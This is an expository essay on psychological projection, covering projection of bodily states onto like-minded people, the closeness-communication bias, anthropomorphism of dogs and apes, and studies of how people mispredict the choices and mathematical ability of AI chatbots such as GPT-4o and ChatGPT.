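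In a second study, 141 students ate salty snacks, some with a cup of water and some without, before reading the same story. The table combines the two studies. "Uncomfortable" readers were outdoors or had no water.

| Judgment of the hiker | Similar politics, uncomfortable reader | Similar politics, comfortable reader | Opposed politics, uncomfortable reader | Opposed politics, comfortable reader |
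|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold was the worst part | 94% | 57% | 55% | 63% |
| Most regretted not packing extra clothes | 81% | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| Coldness, from 0 to 10 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Thirst was the worst part | 71% | 20% | 37% | 26% |
| Most regretted not packing extra water | 54% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| Thirst, from 0 to 10 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The readers' own discomfort raised their ratings of a like-minded hiker by about 2 points out of 10 but barely changed their ratings of an opponent. The small differences that remain for thirst, such as 37% against 26%, are too uncertain to show whether projection onto opponents disappeared or only weakened.

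Ames attributes weaker projection to people switching to a stereotype, but O'Brien and Ellsworth point out that this can't be the whole explanation here, because nobody has a stereotype that Republicans or Democrats feel the cold less. Shivering readers who judged a political opponent seem to have left their own state out of the judgment, and they gave about the same answers as readers in a warm library.

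By the error formula, readers who left their own feeling of cold out of their estimates were correct. Whether a reader is cold at a bus stop has no connection with how cold a lost hiker is, so *c* is zero and *w* should be too. Readers who projected onto a like-minded hiker made the egocentric error, and those who judged an opponent avoided it for an irrelevant reason, the hiker's politics. In the journal version, *More Than Skin Deep*, O'Brien and Ellsworth accordingly describe uncomfortable participants as overestimating how much other people were bothered.

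They are nevertheless more worried about the people who did not project. Being cold doesn't tell a reader whether someone else is cold, but it does remind her how unpleasant cold is, which is also true for anyone with a similar body. Comfortable people tend to underestimate the force of thirst or pain, an error psychologists call the empathy gap. If the readers in the library did this, the shivering readers may have judged the hiker's misery more accurately. The hiker is fictional, so there is no right answer to check either group against.

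O'Brien and Ellsworth give examples where too little projection could do harm. In an earlier study by Nordgren and colleagues, people in pain were less willing to endorse torture, which suggests that lawmakers should try interrogation methods on themselves before approving them. O'Brien and Ellsworth doubt this would work if the lawmakers don't project their pain onto suspected terrorists. The lawmakers would then be overlooking a real similarity, since a suspect's politics don't reduce the pain of a stress position.

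A follow-up with 62 Michigan students gives weaker support to O'Brien and Ellsworth's concern. Students who had not yet had lunch wanted 19% of the university's budget spent on food quality and access to good food, compared with 11% among those who had eaten. Asked about Ohio State, a rival university, both groups said about 11%. The researchers read this as a failure to project hunger onto rivals. But Michigan students eat Michigan's food, so the hungry students may have wanted better food for themselves.

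In *Projection of visceral needs*, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) reported two more studies of thirst. People projected more when the researchers made them thirsty and left the thirst unsatisfied. Ahn and colleagues also found that projection depends on a general sense of similarity to the target.

### Friends, spouses and strangers

Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, found that in some kinds of communication people make more egocentric errors with those close to them than with strangers. Egocentric error therefore does not simply grow with distance. They suggest that people watch for differences in a stranger's perspective because they expect to find them, and are less watchful with a friend.

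Savitsky and colleagues' first study used the director task, with 96 University of Chicago students as listeners. The 48 directors each took part twice, once with a friend and once with a stranger. For example, the director asked for "the mouse" when she could see only a computer mouse but the listener could also see a toy one. The researchers kept only pairs whose ratings confirmed that they were close friends or virtual strangers.

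Listeners glanced at the hidden object about equally often whether the director was a friend (63%) or a stranger (65%), so friendship made no difference to their first reading of the instruction. But they corrected that reading less well with friends, taking longer to settle on the right object and moving the hidden one in 24% of trials, compared with 15% with strangers.

These figures fit the idea that people start from their own view and put less effort into adjusting it for a friend. The extra errors may also come partly from misplaced trust in the speaker. Hawkins and colleagues showed that listeners reasonably rely on speakers to choose clear words, and people may rely on friends for this even more than on strangers. But the directors followed a script for the critical objects, so they couldn't give the help that friends normally provide.

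The other two studies avoid this problem by testing speakers. Sixty Williams College students took part with a friend, and 24 couples, married for an average of 14 years, took part together. In each session, two pairs sat in a circle facing away from one another. A speaker read out ten ambiguous phrases, trying to convey one of four possible meanings for each. "What have you been up to?" could express irritation that someone was late, interest in their wellbeing, suspicion of an affair, or a hint about a surprise party. The three listeners each chose a meaning, and the speaker guessed how many phrases each of them had understood.

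All the listeners did better than chance. The students' friends did slightly better than strangers, though the difference could be due to luck, and spouses did no better than strangers. Yet speakers expected their friends and spouses to understand far more than strangers would. The married speakers rated their confidence at 6.3 out of 10 for their spouse and 5.0 for strangers. Their spouses were just as overconfident when they were listening, and nobody's confidence predicted their accuracy.

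Savitsky and colleagues don't claim that friendship makes communication worse overall. Close friends can ask for clarification more comfortably, and Hoch's point about valid projection applies especially to them, because a friend's perspective often matches one's own. Savitsky and colleagues quote the chef Anthony Bourdain, who could raise an eyebrow at his sous-chef across the kitchen and the job would get done. Shared history can also help. In a word-guessing game, one wife described a mini-skirt as the thing she wasn't allowed to wear to Supercross, and her husband got the answer immediately. Evidence on whether friends generally understand each other better is scarce and mixed.

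The friends and spouses misjudged the extent of the overlap. Savitsky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which perceived similarity rose more steeply with the length or closeness of a relationship than actual similarity did. In terms of the formula, *c* rises with closeness but *w* rises faster, so the penalty for misweighting can be larger with a spouse than with a stranger. People may also assume that closeness in one subject extends to another. The writer Geeta Kothari described expecting her husband to know which spice she meant when she had forgotten its English name, although he couldn't identify some spices.

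The pattern appears early in life. *Closeness-communication bias*, from the University of Konstanz, reports that four- to six-year-olds overestimate how much knowledge they share with their caregivers. The pattern also occurs between people whose only tie is a similar language. Researchers at the University of Chicago found that people listening to a speaker of a closely related language grossly overestimated how well they had understood her intention, and were as overconfident as native speakers of her language. The researchers attribute the illusion to the linguistic overlap, since recognising many of the words makes people think they have grasped the meaning.

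### Feeling similar and being similar

In both Savitsky's study of friends and O'Brien and Ellsworth's study of judgments about hikers, people projected more onto those who seemed more like them, as Ames had proposed. The results seem to conflict because closeness increased egocentric error in the first study, while political distance appeared to reduce empathy in the second. But similarity isn't always relevant to the judgment being made. A director who is a friend still can't see into a covered slot, and a hiker who shares someone's politics isn't necessarily cold when that person is.

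Actual similarity has to be worked out separately for each question. Two sisters may have almost the same tolerance for chilli but unrelated tastes in music, so each should give her own reaction a high weight when predicting whether the other will find a dish too hot, and a low weight when predicting whether she will like a song. People often seem to use a single overall impression of likeness for every question. Charlotte Morris, a trial consultant who responded to O'Brien and Ellsworth in The Jury Expert, warns lawyers about a version of this mistake. A juror whose doctor once prescribed her son the wrong medicine may look like an ideal ally for an injured patient, but she may not share the patient's view if her son recovered and she believes that doctors are only human.

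People's impression of how similar a group is to them is also easy to change, even when the actual similarity stays the same. Ames, Mor and Toma put people in a frame of mind to look for either differences or similarities. When people started the comparison with themselves in mind, looking for differences made them notice how the group differed from them, so they projected less and stereotyped more. Looking for differences had the opposite effect when they started with the group in mind.

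Perceived similarity is still a better guide to how much to project than nothing, as the reasonable drop for out-groups suggests. But with someone close, the usual danger is that *w* exceeds *c*, as when a person assumes that her spouse knows what she knows. With someone distant, *w* may fall below *c* on matters where people are much alike, such as pain. People can then make an error that isn't egocentric, caused by whatever they put in place of their own view.

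A stereotype is an estimate of the group difference, and it can be right. Suppose a logger is predicting an environmentalist's view on a question where their groups differ by half a standard deviation and their individual views are otherwise unrelated. If he gives his own view a weight of 0.4 and ignores the group difference, his expected squared error is 1 + 0.16 + 0.25, or 1.41. If he drops his own view and estimates the difference correctly, his error is 1.00, the best he can do without knowing more about the person. If he thinks the difference is twice its real size, his error is 1.25, still better than projecting. If he thinks it is three times its real size, his error is 2.00. In this invented case, a stereotype becomes worse than naive projection once it puts the difference at more than about 2.3 times its real size.

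A person may also imagine a difference where none exists, which adds the square of the imagined gap to the error. Epley and colleagues noted that partisans are prone to this kind of exaggeration. So telling people to stop projecting onto a group they dislike could easily make their predictions worse, unless they also learn something accurate about the group.

Someone relying on a bad stereotype may not realize it is wrong. PsyPost's *People are overconfident in their ability to predict the beliefs* describes research in which people predicted the views of their own group and of an out-group. More confident people were more accurate about their own group but more likely to be wrong about the out-group. PsyPost attributes this to people learning about their own group by meeting its members, and about other groups largely through the news and word of mouth.

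## Projecting human states onto animals

The error formula works only if the target has some amount of the state in question. An animal may have none, like the guest who could not smell the cumin. Suppose dogs can't feel guilt, and an owner wonders how guilty her dog feels about a chewed shoe. She is wrong if she gives her own sense of guilt a weight of 0.4, and still wrong if she lowers the weight to zero, because she then expects the dog to feel an average amount of guilt. She needs to learn that dogs feel none, and she can't do that by changing how much she relies on herself.

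The animal may also have a state that the person lacks. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose bats as his example because nearly everyone accepts that mammals have experiences, yet the main sense of most bats is unlike any of ours. These bats make rapid high-frequency shrieks and use the echoes to perceive distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as we do by sight. Nagel defines a creature as having conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself.

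Nagel argues that a person who imagines having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in their mouth at dusk and spending the day hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Adding to, subtracting from or modifying their own experience doesn't solve the problem, because all the material comes from a human mind. In simulation terms, the fault lies in the process the person runs, so even perfectly quarantining their own mental states would not help.

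Nagel thinks we can reasonably say that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and that their sonar is a form of three-dimensional perception. But we lack a conception of the specific character of these experiences. Our understanding of it is a matter of degree, because we can take up another creature's point of view roughly or partially. He notes that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. The same difficulty exists between people. Nagel can't grasp the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, though he doesn't doubt that it exists.

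Failing to imagine a mental state is also not evidence that an animal lacks it. Nagel imagines intelligent Martians who cannot conceive of human experience and reach a conclusion we know is wrong, that humans have only a few general types of mental state.

McGinn argues in *Bat Science* that knowledge of experience always starts from one's own case, so nobody can fully know a kind of experience they have never had. Nagel was less pessimistic. He proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that creatures incapable of having them could understand. He expected it to leave something out, but thought it might capture the structure of perception.

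A bat can judge how far away a moth is by how long an echo takes to return, which is about 10 milliseconds from 1.7 metres and half that from half the distance. A biologist can use this to predict when the bat will close in, without any idea of what the echo is like for the bat. Nagel's argument therefore limits what we can conceive of a bat's experience much more than what we can predict about its behaviour.

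### The guilty look

Few people are confident that they know how it feels to use sonar. People are more easily misled about dogs, because dogs often behave like us. For example, an owner comes home to a chewed shoe, and her dog lowers its head, looks away and slinks off. She would behave like that if she felt guilty, so she concludes that the dog feels guilty.

The psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this inference in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009). She filmed 14 dogs with their owners. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room, and the dog then either got to eat the treat or didn't. When the owner returned, the experimenter reported what the dog had done, sometimes falsely. Owners who believed their dog had eaten the treat scolded it, and the others greeted their dog warmly. Horowitz counted the behaviours that owners associate with a guilty look.

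The design produces four situations, and the two explanations of the look make different predictions for two of them.

| What the dog did | What the owner believed | Prediction if the look expresses guilt | Prediction if the look responds to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the treat | Ate it | Look | Look |
| Ate the treat | Left it alone | Look | No look |
| Left it alone | Ate it | No look | Look |
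| Left it alone | Left it alone | No look | No look |

At home, owners mostly see the first and last rows, where they scold dogs that have misbehaved and greet dogs that haven't. The explanations predict the same behavior in those rows, so an owner can live with a dog for ten years without seeing evidence against guilt. Horowitz created the two middle rows by giving owners false reports about whether their dogs had misbehaved.

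Dogs that had eaten the treat showed no more of the guilty look than dogs that hadn't, but dogs whose owners scolded them showed more of it than dogs whose owners didn't. Scolding had a stronger effect on dogs that had obeyed. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* plausibly suggests that dogs may have learned that the look cuts a scolding short. An owner who comes home suspicious and speaks sharply can therefore cause the look she takes as a sign of guilt.

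Fourteen dogs is a small sample, but later experiments support the same conclusion. In a 2012 study by Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi, owners who relied on their dog's greeting alone could not tell whether it had eaten food in their absence. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) found that neither a dog's misdeed nor visible evidence of it when the owner returned affected whether the dog gave the guilty look. They suggest that dogs may show the look only while their owners are scolding them.

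An owner can use these findings to judge how strongly the look suggests that her dog has misbehaved. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her dog has raided the bin, and the dog greets her with its head down. If dogs do this equally often whether or not they have raided the bin, she should still think the chance is 30%.

These experiments remove the main reason people give for believing that dogs feel guilt, but they don't show that dogs never feel it. A dog might feel guilt but show it in some other way, or not at all. The dogs in Horowitz's experiment may also not have seen eating the treat as disobedience, since the owner who had forbidden it was gone and another person was in charge. A child whose father shouts at her for something she didn't do may well hang her head too, but we don't conclude that children can't feel guilt.

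### Why people reach for human explanations

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, motives or emotions to something that isn't human. Some people do it more than others, and the same person may do it with a dog but not with a beetle. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains this variation with three factors.

People project human states onto animals partly because knowledge about humans comes to mind readily and seems to apply well. They learn about themselves and other humans early and in great detail, and most know far less about any other species, so human psychology is usually the most accessible basis for guessing what an animal wants. They can correct the guess if they know something better, much as a listener can adjust an egocentric reading of an instruction, but most people know nothing better about most animals. de Waal (1997), in *Are we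 in anthropodenial?*, gives the example of a grinning rhesus monkey. A visitor who knows only human smiles will think the monkey is delighted, but a primatologist knows that rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when intimidated and that the grin signals submission.

The second factor is the wish to understand and predict, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo call effectance motivation. Explaining a baffling animal in human terms gives people expectations about what it will do. In five studies, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people anthropomorphised a thing more when it seemed unpredictable or when they had an incentive to predict it correctly. Doing so made the thing seem more predictable to them, but that doesn't show that their predictions were right.

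The third factor is the wish for company, or sociality motivation. Someone who lacks human contact can partly make up for it by treating a pet as a person, so she has a reason to see it as one. The wish also keeps human concepts on her mind, so she is more likely to use them when she next makes a guess about the animal.

Only the first factor has much to do with an animal's actual similarity to humans, and even it depends on perceived similarity. The other two can raise the projection weight while actual similarity stays the same. The wish to predict may even raise the weight when it should be low, because an animal that keeps surprising us is often one that human psychology fits badly. A dog owner is subject to all three factors, because she knows people better than she knows dogs, wants to know what happened while she was out, and probably keeps the dog for company.

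### Anthropodenial

The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes mocked people for giving their gods human form, and suggested that horses, if they could draw, would draw their gods as horses. De Waal, a primatologist, thought scientists had taken warnings against anthropomorphism too far. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite error, "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals" or to the animal-like characteristics of humans.

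De Waal's main case is Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about 20 feet into the primate exhibit. Binti picked him up, sat on a log with him in her lap, patted his back and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists warned against calling this compassion. People had raised her and taught her to care for an infant using a stuffed animal, so these scientists thought she might have been acting on a confused maternal instinct. De Waal replied that nobody reasons this way about a man who rescues an injured dog, even if he grew up around a kennel and people had always praised his kindness to animals. He also thought it unlikely that an ape with her own 17-month-old on her back would mistake a blond boy in sneakers for a young gorilla.

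The reply exposes a double standard, but judging Binti and the man by the same standard doesn't establish Binti's motive. Upbringing and sympathy could both have influenced her, as they could have influenced the man, and de Waal says he doesn't know what went through her head.

Both sides appeal to simplicity. The traditional rule, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in the 1890s, is not to credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one can explain its behaviour. De Waal argues that simplicity can also favour the richer explanation. If two closely related species behave in the same way, he says, their mental processes are probably the same too, and claiming that those processes differ hugely requires an extra assumption.

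Morgan's rule minimises the abilities we credit to an animal, while de Waal's minimises the changes that must have happened since it and humans shared an ancestor. De Waal's argument is therefore stronger for close relatives such as gorillas, which separated from humans roughly 10 million years ago, than for dogs, which separated from us roughly 90 million years ago. *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* quotes de Waal as writing that anthropomorphism is more helpful, and anthropodenial more dangerous, the closer a species is to us.

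The argument also depends on correctly judging that the two species behave in the same way, and human observers make that judgment by eye. They can mistake a rhesus grin for a smile, even though rhesus monkeys are much more closely related to us than dogs are. De Waal responds that observers should learn a species' habits first, and he calls the result informed anthropomorphism. This is good advice, but the inference then rests mostly on knowledge of the species rather than on its likeness to us.

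De Waal later went further and took the personal view that every human emotion has a parallel in animals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*. In *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, Rik Smits complained that he had replaced one dogma with another. The criticism has some force if the parallel is a starting assumption, because assuming that animals share our emotions can keep researchers from considering evidence as effectively as assuming that they don't.

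It is reasonable to test the simplest explanation first, but its simplicity is a poor reason to stop testing. De Waal ends by asking whether we would rather risk overestimating an animal's mental life or underestimating it, and says there is no simple answer. The answer probably depends on the mental state in question. An owner who wrongly thinks her dog feels guilty may punish it for things it can't connect with the punishment, but someone who wrongly denies that an animal feels pain may do it far more harm.

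### Changing the supposed cause

Horowitz's method works for many other claims about animals. A human explanation of a behaviour usually names a cause, such as having disobeyed. Researchers can change that cause while keeping everything else the same, then change the other likely causes while keeping that one the same, and see which changes affect the behaviour.

De Waal recommends using anthropomorphism as a source of ideas to test. For example, after watching chimpanzees for a long time, researchers began to suspect that some gave false alarms to distract others from stolen food or forbidden sex. If the alarms are deceptive, a chimpanzee should give more of them when it has food to hide and rivals nearby could take it. If the alarms come from general excitement about food, the presence of rivals should make no difference.

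The test separates two explanations only when they predict different behaviour. A chimpanzee called Georgia used to fill her mouth with water, wait among the others with her lips closed, and spray visitors who came close. Once, as she approached de Waal, he looked her in the eye, pointed at her and said in Dutch that he had seen her. She stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest. De Waal thinks she sensed that he knew her plan. A behaviourist, who explains actions by past rewards and punishments, could say that people who stare and point had never rewarded her with a shriek. Telling these explanations apart would require varying what the visitor knows but not how he acts. For example, he could watch her fill her mouth on some days and not on others, then approach the same way each time.

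Some claims can't be tested this way. Researchers can't repeatedly put children in a gorilla enclosure to see how the gorillas respond. And even if dogs had looked guilty only after eating the treat, this would have shown that they keep track of what they have done and respond to it. It would not have shown whether they feel guilt as humans do, which is the kind of question Nagel raised in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?"

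## People predicting AI from human experience

A chatbot such as ChatGPT resembles people for a different reason than a gorilla does. Gorillas and humans inherited their likeness from a common ancestor, which is why de Waal trusted it. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of human writing. It writes like a person, but its choices and mistakes may not closely match a person's. Researchers can measure this more easily than they can measure guilt in dogs, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and compare its answers with what people predicted.

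He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) did this for decisions about money in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant made nine decisions involving tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two were bets, one was a choice between an earlier and a later payment, and four asked how many tokens to give to a stranger. The other two were games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a guessing game, the winner is the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average guess.

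The participants then read the instruction the researchers had given an AI chatbot, which was to choose on behalf of a busy user. They predicted the chatbot's average answer to each problem and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the true average. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the participants didn't know which model it was.

He and colleagues distinguish two errors. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting a non-human target to be closer to the average human than it is. Self-projection means expecting a target to share one's own individual traits, beyond what one expects of people in general. Suppose most people give away 27 tokens and the AI gives away 49. Someone who expects the AI to give about 27 shows anthropomorphic projection. If stingy people expect a stingier AI than generous people do, they show self-projection.

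The first error depends on the anticipated share, *k*, the fraction of the gap between people and the AI that participants allow for. The second error is the projection weight, *w*. (The researchers write these as *r* and *ρ*.) In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people instead of the AI's. The last column of the table shows the results.

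| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice | Anticipated share (*k*) | Weight (*w*) predicting GPT-4o | Weight (*w*) predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance to triple | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Tokens in 60 days as good as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
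| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
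| Guess two thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Participants seem to have anticipated 8% to 20% of the difference.

Even that may be too high. In the first bet, people wagered 32 tokens and expected the AI to wager more, but it wagered far less. He and colleagues calculate the anticipated share from distances and ignore direction, so this bet gets a share of 0.15 although participants' predictions were in the wrong direction. With direction included, the share is about −0.22.

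The gifts raise a similar doubt, because participants may have foreseen almost nothing about how much more generous GPT-4o is than people and simply overestimated everyone's generosity. They expected GPT-4o to give 4.4 tokens more from an endowment of 100 than they themselves gave, but participants in the second experiment expected other people to give 3.8 tokens more than people actually gave. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ in age and answered eight months apart. The first group did better on the delayed payment and the prisoner's dilemma, where their predictions moved toward the AI's choice by much more than the second group's predictions differed from people's actual choices.

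### Projecting one's own taste onto an AI

Participants who gave more expected GPT-4o to give more, and those who bet more expected it to bet more. This relationship was reliably positive in all nine problems.

The participants might have just repeated their own answers as predictions. He and colleagues checked this by having them predict the AI's choice in a tenth problem, a gift from 200 tokens, that they had not faced themselves. Those who had been generous in the other gift problems still expected a more generous AI. Their gifts explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their bets explained less than 4%. So participants seem to have projected a trait, such as generosity, and not just a specific answer.

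The results also rule out a simple mixture of one's own choice and the AI's actual choice. The two weights in such a mixture would add up to 1, but their sum was between 0.28 and 0.60. For the 100-token gift, the average pattern is equivalent to weights of 0.35 on one's own choice, 0.20 on GPT-4o's actual choice and 0.45 on the average person's choice.

GPT-4o gave the same answer whoever was predicting it, so the actual similarity, *c*, was zero, and someone who knew its answer should have given their own choice zero weight. But participants didn't know its answer. If they assumed that the AI would act much as people do, their own choice was a clue to what people do, for the reason Dawes gave, and so indirectly a clue to the AI. Self-projection onto an AI could then be an indirect form of the false consensus effect. This fits the second experiment, where the weight for the AI, averaged over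 the nine problems, was 0.87 times the weight for other people. If so, the mistake was less in using oneself as evidence than in assuming that evidence about people is evidence about GPT-4o.

### What each error costs

The 100-token gift shows the size of the two errors. People gave 27.27 tokens on average (standard deviation 25.67), and GPT-4o gave 48.94. The group difference, *b*, is therefore 21.67/25.67, or 0.84 standard deviations. The average prediction was 31.68 tokens, 4.41 above the human average, so *k* is 4.41/21.67, or 0.20. The projection weight is 0.35.

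GPT-4o has no individual taste for a predictor to miss, so the first term of the error formula, the uncertainty that she can't remove, disappears. With *c* at zero, what remains is:

*w*² + (1 − *k*)²*b*² = 0.35² + 0.80² × 0.84² ≈ 0.12 + 0.45

Nearly four fifths of this error comes from missing the difference between the average person and GPT-4o. A participant who stopped projecting her own generosity but still expected the AI to behave like the average person would remove only the smaller part. To remove the rest, she would need to know that GPT-4o splits the money about evenly.

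Real predictions also vary for reasons that neither term covers, such as careless guessing or different ideas about what an AI is for. In this problem, that variation adds about 0.88, more than the two errors combined.

Participants predicted other people far more accurately than they predicted AI. In the second experiment, the average prediction for the 100-token gift missed by 3.8 tokens for other people and 17.3 tokens for GPT-4o. This was largely because participants were predicting people from their own group, so there was no group difference to miss. They did not project less onto other people. Their projection weight was 0.55, and its square, 0.30, is more than twice the error from self-projection onto the AI. He and colleagues suggest that, for now, people are better at predicting other people than at predicting AI.

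Experience with AI did not clearly help. People who used AI tools on at least two days a week projected slightly less than others, but the difference could be due to chance. People who had tried a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude projected slightly more than those who hadn't. Paying subscribers were no different, and no measure of experience was associated with more accurate predictions of GPT-4o. Using a chatbot for tasks like drafting emails may not show people how it divides money.

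The 11% of participants who copied text from the experiment's web page made errors about 15% smaller than the others'. The researchers suspect that some of them pasted the problems into a chatbot. Doing so would go against the intent of the experiment, but Epley and colleagues found that asking the target also works when people predict other people.

### Which results depend on the model

He and colleagues also gave the problems to three other models, OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash. The table compares the same predictions with each model's choices. The third column shows the second term of the error formula for the 100-token gift.

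| Model | Tokens given from 100 (people predicted 31.7) | Cost of missing the group difference | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (people predicted 51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 0.45 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.4 | 0.00 | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 88.9 | 4.96 | 0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.0 | 1.52 | 50% |

If the researchers had chosen GPT-4o-mini as their target instead of GPT-4o, the same predictions of the AI's generosity would have seemed almost perfect. With Gemini-1.5-Pro, they would have seemed eleven times more wrong than they did with GPT-4o. The size of the group difference, and therefore the anticipated share, depends on both the people and the model. All four models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the shares of 0.08 to 0.20 shouldn't be read as a constant of human psychology.

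The projection weight is more robust because it depends only on the participants' own choices and predictions. He and colleagues expect self-projection to persist whenever people with different preferences predict the same AI answer, however good that answer is. The error it causes could still change, though, because the chatbot in the experiment knew nothing about the user it was choosing for. An assistant that has seen a user's past decisions might choose more generously for a generous user, in which case *c* would be above zero and that user would be right to project to some extent.

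### Handing decisions to an AI

He and colleagues then use a mathematical model to study how these errors would affect someone's decision whether to let an AI act for her. This part is theoretical, since nobody in the experiment delegated a decision.

Suppose a charity asks a woman for a donation. She knows how charities vary in general but not how good this one is. She can give her usual amount, put effort into reading the charity's accounts and then give exactly the right amount, or let an AI decide, which takes no effort. The AI has perfect information about the charity, but it always gives too much or too little by some amount *b*. Her loss is the square of the difference between the amount given and the right amount, in units where giving her usual amount loses 1 on average.

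If she delegates, she loses *b*², but if she anticipates only a share *k* of the AI's bias, she expects to lose *k*²*b*². With a *k* of 0.2, she expects one twenty-fifth of the real loss. She will therefore consider delegating to any AI whose bias is below 5, although someone who knew the truth would never delegate to one whose bias was above 1. He et al. prove that people who make this error delegate too often, and more often the smaller *k* is.

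A better AI can leave her worse off. Suppose the AI's bias is 5.1. She expects delegating to lose 1.04, decides that her usual donation is better, and loses at most 1. The developer then reduces the bias to 4.9. Now she expects delegating to lose 0.96, and if she would rather lose that much than read the accounts, she delegates. Her actual loss is 24. The improvement aligned the AI's choices more closely with what she wants, but it also led her to rely on the AI long before its bias was small enough to justify that.

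This harm can't happen to someone who judges the AI correctly, or to someone who delegates equally often however good the AI is. The example depends on a small improvement changing her decision, and a bias near 5 is extreme. With enough further improvement the harm disappears, since an AI without bias would give the right amount.

Self-projection has a similar effect, but it can also leave people with more unusual tastes better off. Suppose the AI has no bias and always gives what the average person would want to give, and that a person who keeps the decision loses at most 1. A woman whose ideal donation is 1.5 units above the average would lose 2.25 by delegating. If she projects her own taste onto the AI with a weight of 0.4, she expects to lose only 0.81, so she may delegate. A woman whose ideal is 1.7 units above the average expects to lose 1.04 with the same weight, so she keeps the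 decision.

This theory's weak point is that it holds *k* and *w* fixed while people use the AI. The donor would presumably learn if she found out afterwards what the right donation was. But often she wouldn't find out, and the participants in the experiment received no feedback either.

### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) examines how people judge an AI's competence, as opposed to its preferences, and includes a study of mathematics problems in which participants got feedback. Dreyfuss and Raux define "human projection" as relying on features that matter for human performance, such as the difficulty of a task for people, to predict how an AI will perform.

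A student who can't multiply seven by eight will probably fail at algebra, and one who solves a hard geometry problem can probably multiply. Failing an easy task or succeeding at a hard one is therefore strong evidence of a person's ability. This inference assumes that the same tasks are easy or hard for everybody, but tasks that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for a chatbot, and easy ones aren't necessarily easy. Early versions of ChatGPT passed an MBA exam in operations management but miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry".

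Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone solves, so a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

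Other participants each predicted performance on ten problems, 222 for a randomly chosen person and 911 for ChatGPT. Both groups expected lower scores on problems that are harder for people. Predictions for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. They were too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones.

As mathematics problems got harder, people's predictions of success fell only half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the person, predictions for that person fell almost exactly as they did for ChatGPT. So people seem to have pictured ChatGPT as somebody very good at mathematics, rather than only partly projecting human difficulty onto it. They expected it to do worse on harder problems, but by less than most people would.

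Each participant then saw one success or failure on an easy or hard problem and revised a prediction about another problem. A success on a hard problem raised expectations more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one. Participants revised their predictions this way for both people and ChatGPT, although with ChatGPT the difficulty of the problem carried no information.

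### Learning from results

People who believe in a single scale of ability tend to draw all-or-nothing conclusions about what to give an AI. A manager who sees an AI beat her staff at hard problems will infer that it is more able, and so better at easy problems too, and she will hand over everything. If she sees it do badly at easy problems, she will hand over nothing, and then she gets no more evidence that could change her mind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto AI never settles on giving it only the tasks it does better than her staff.

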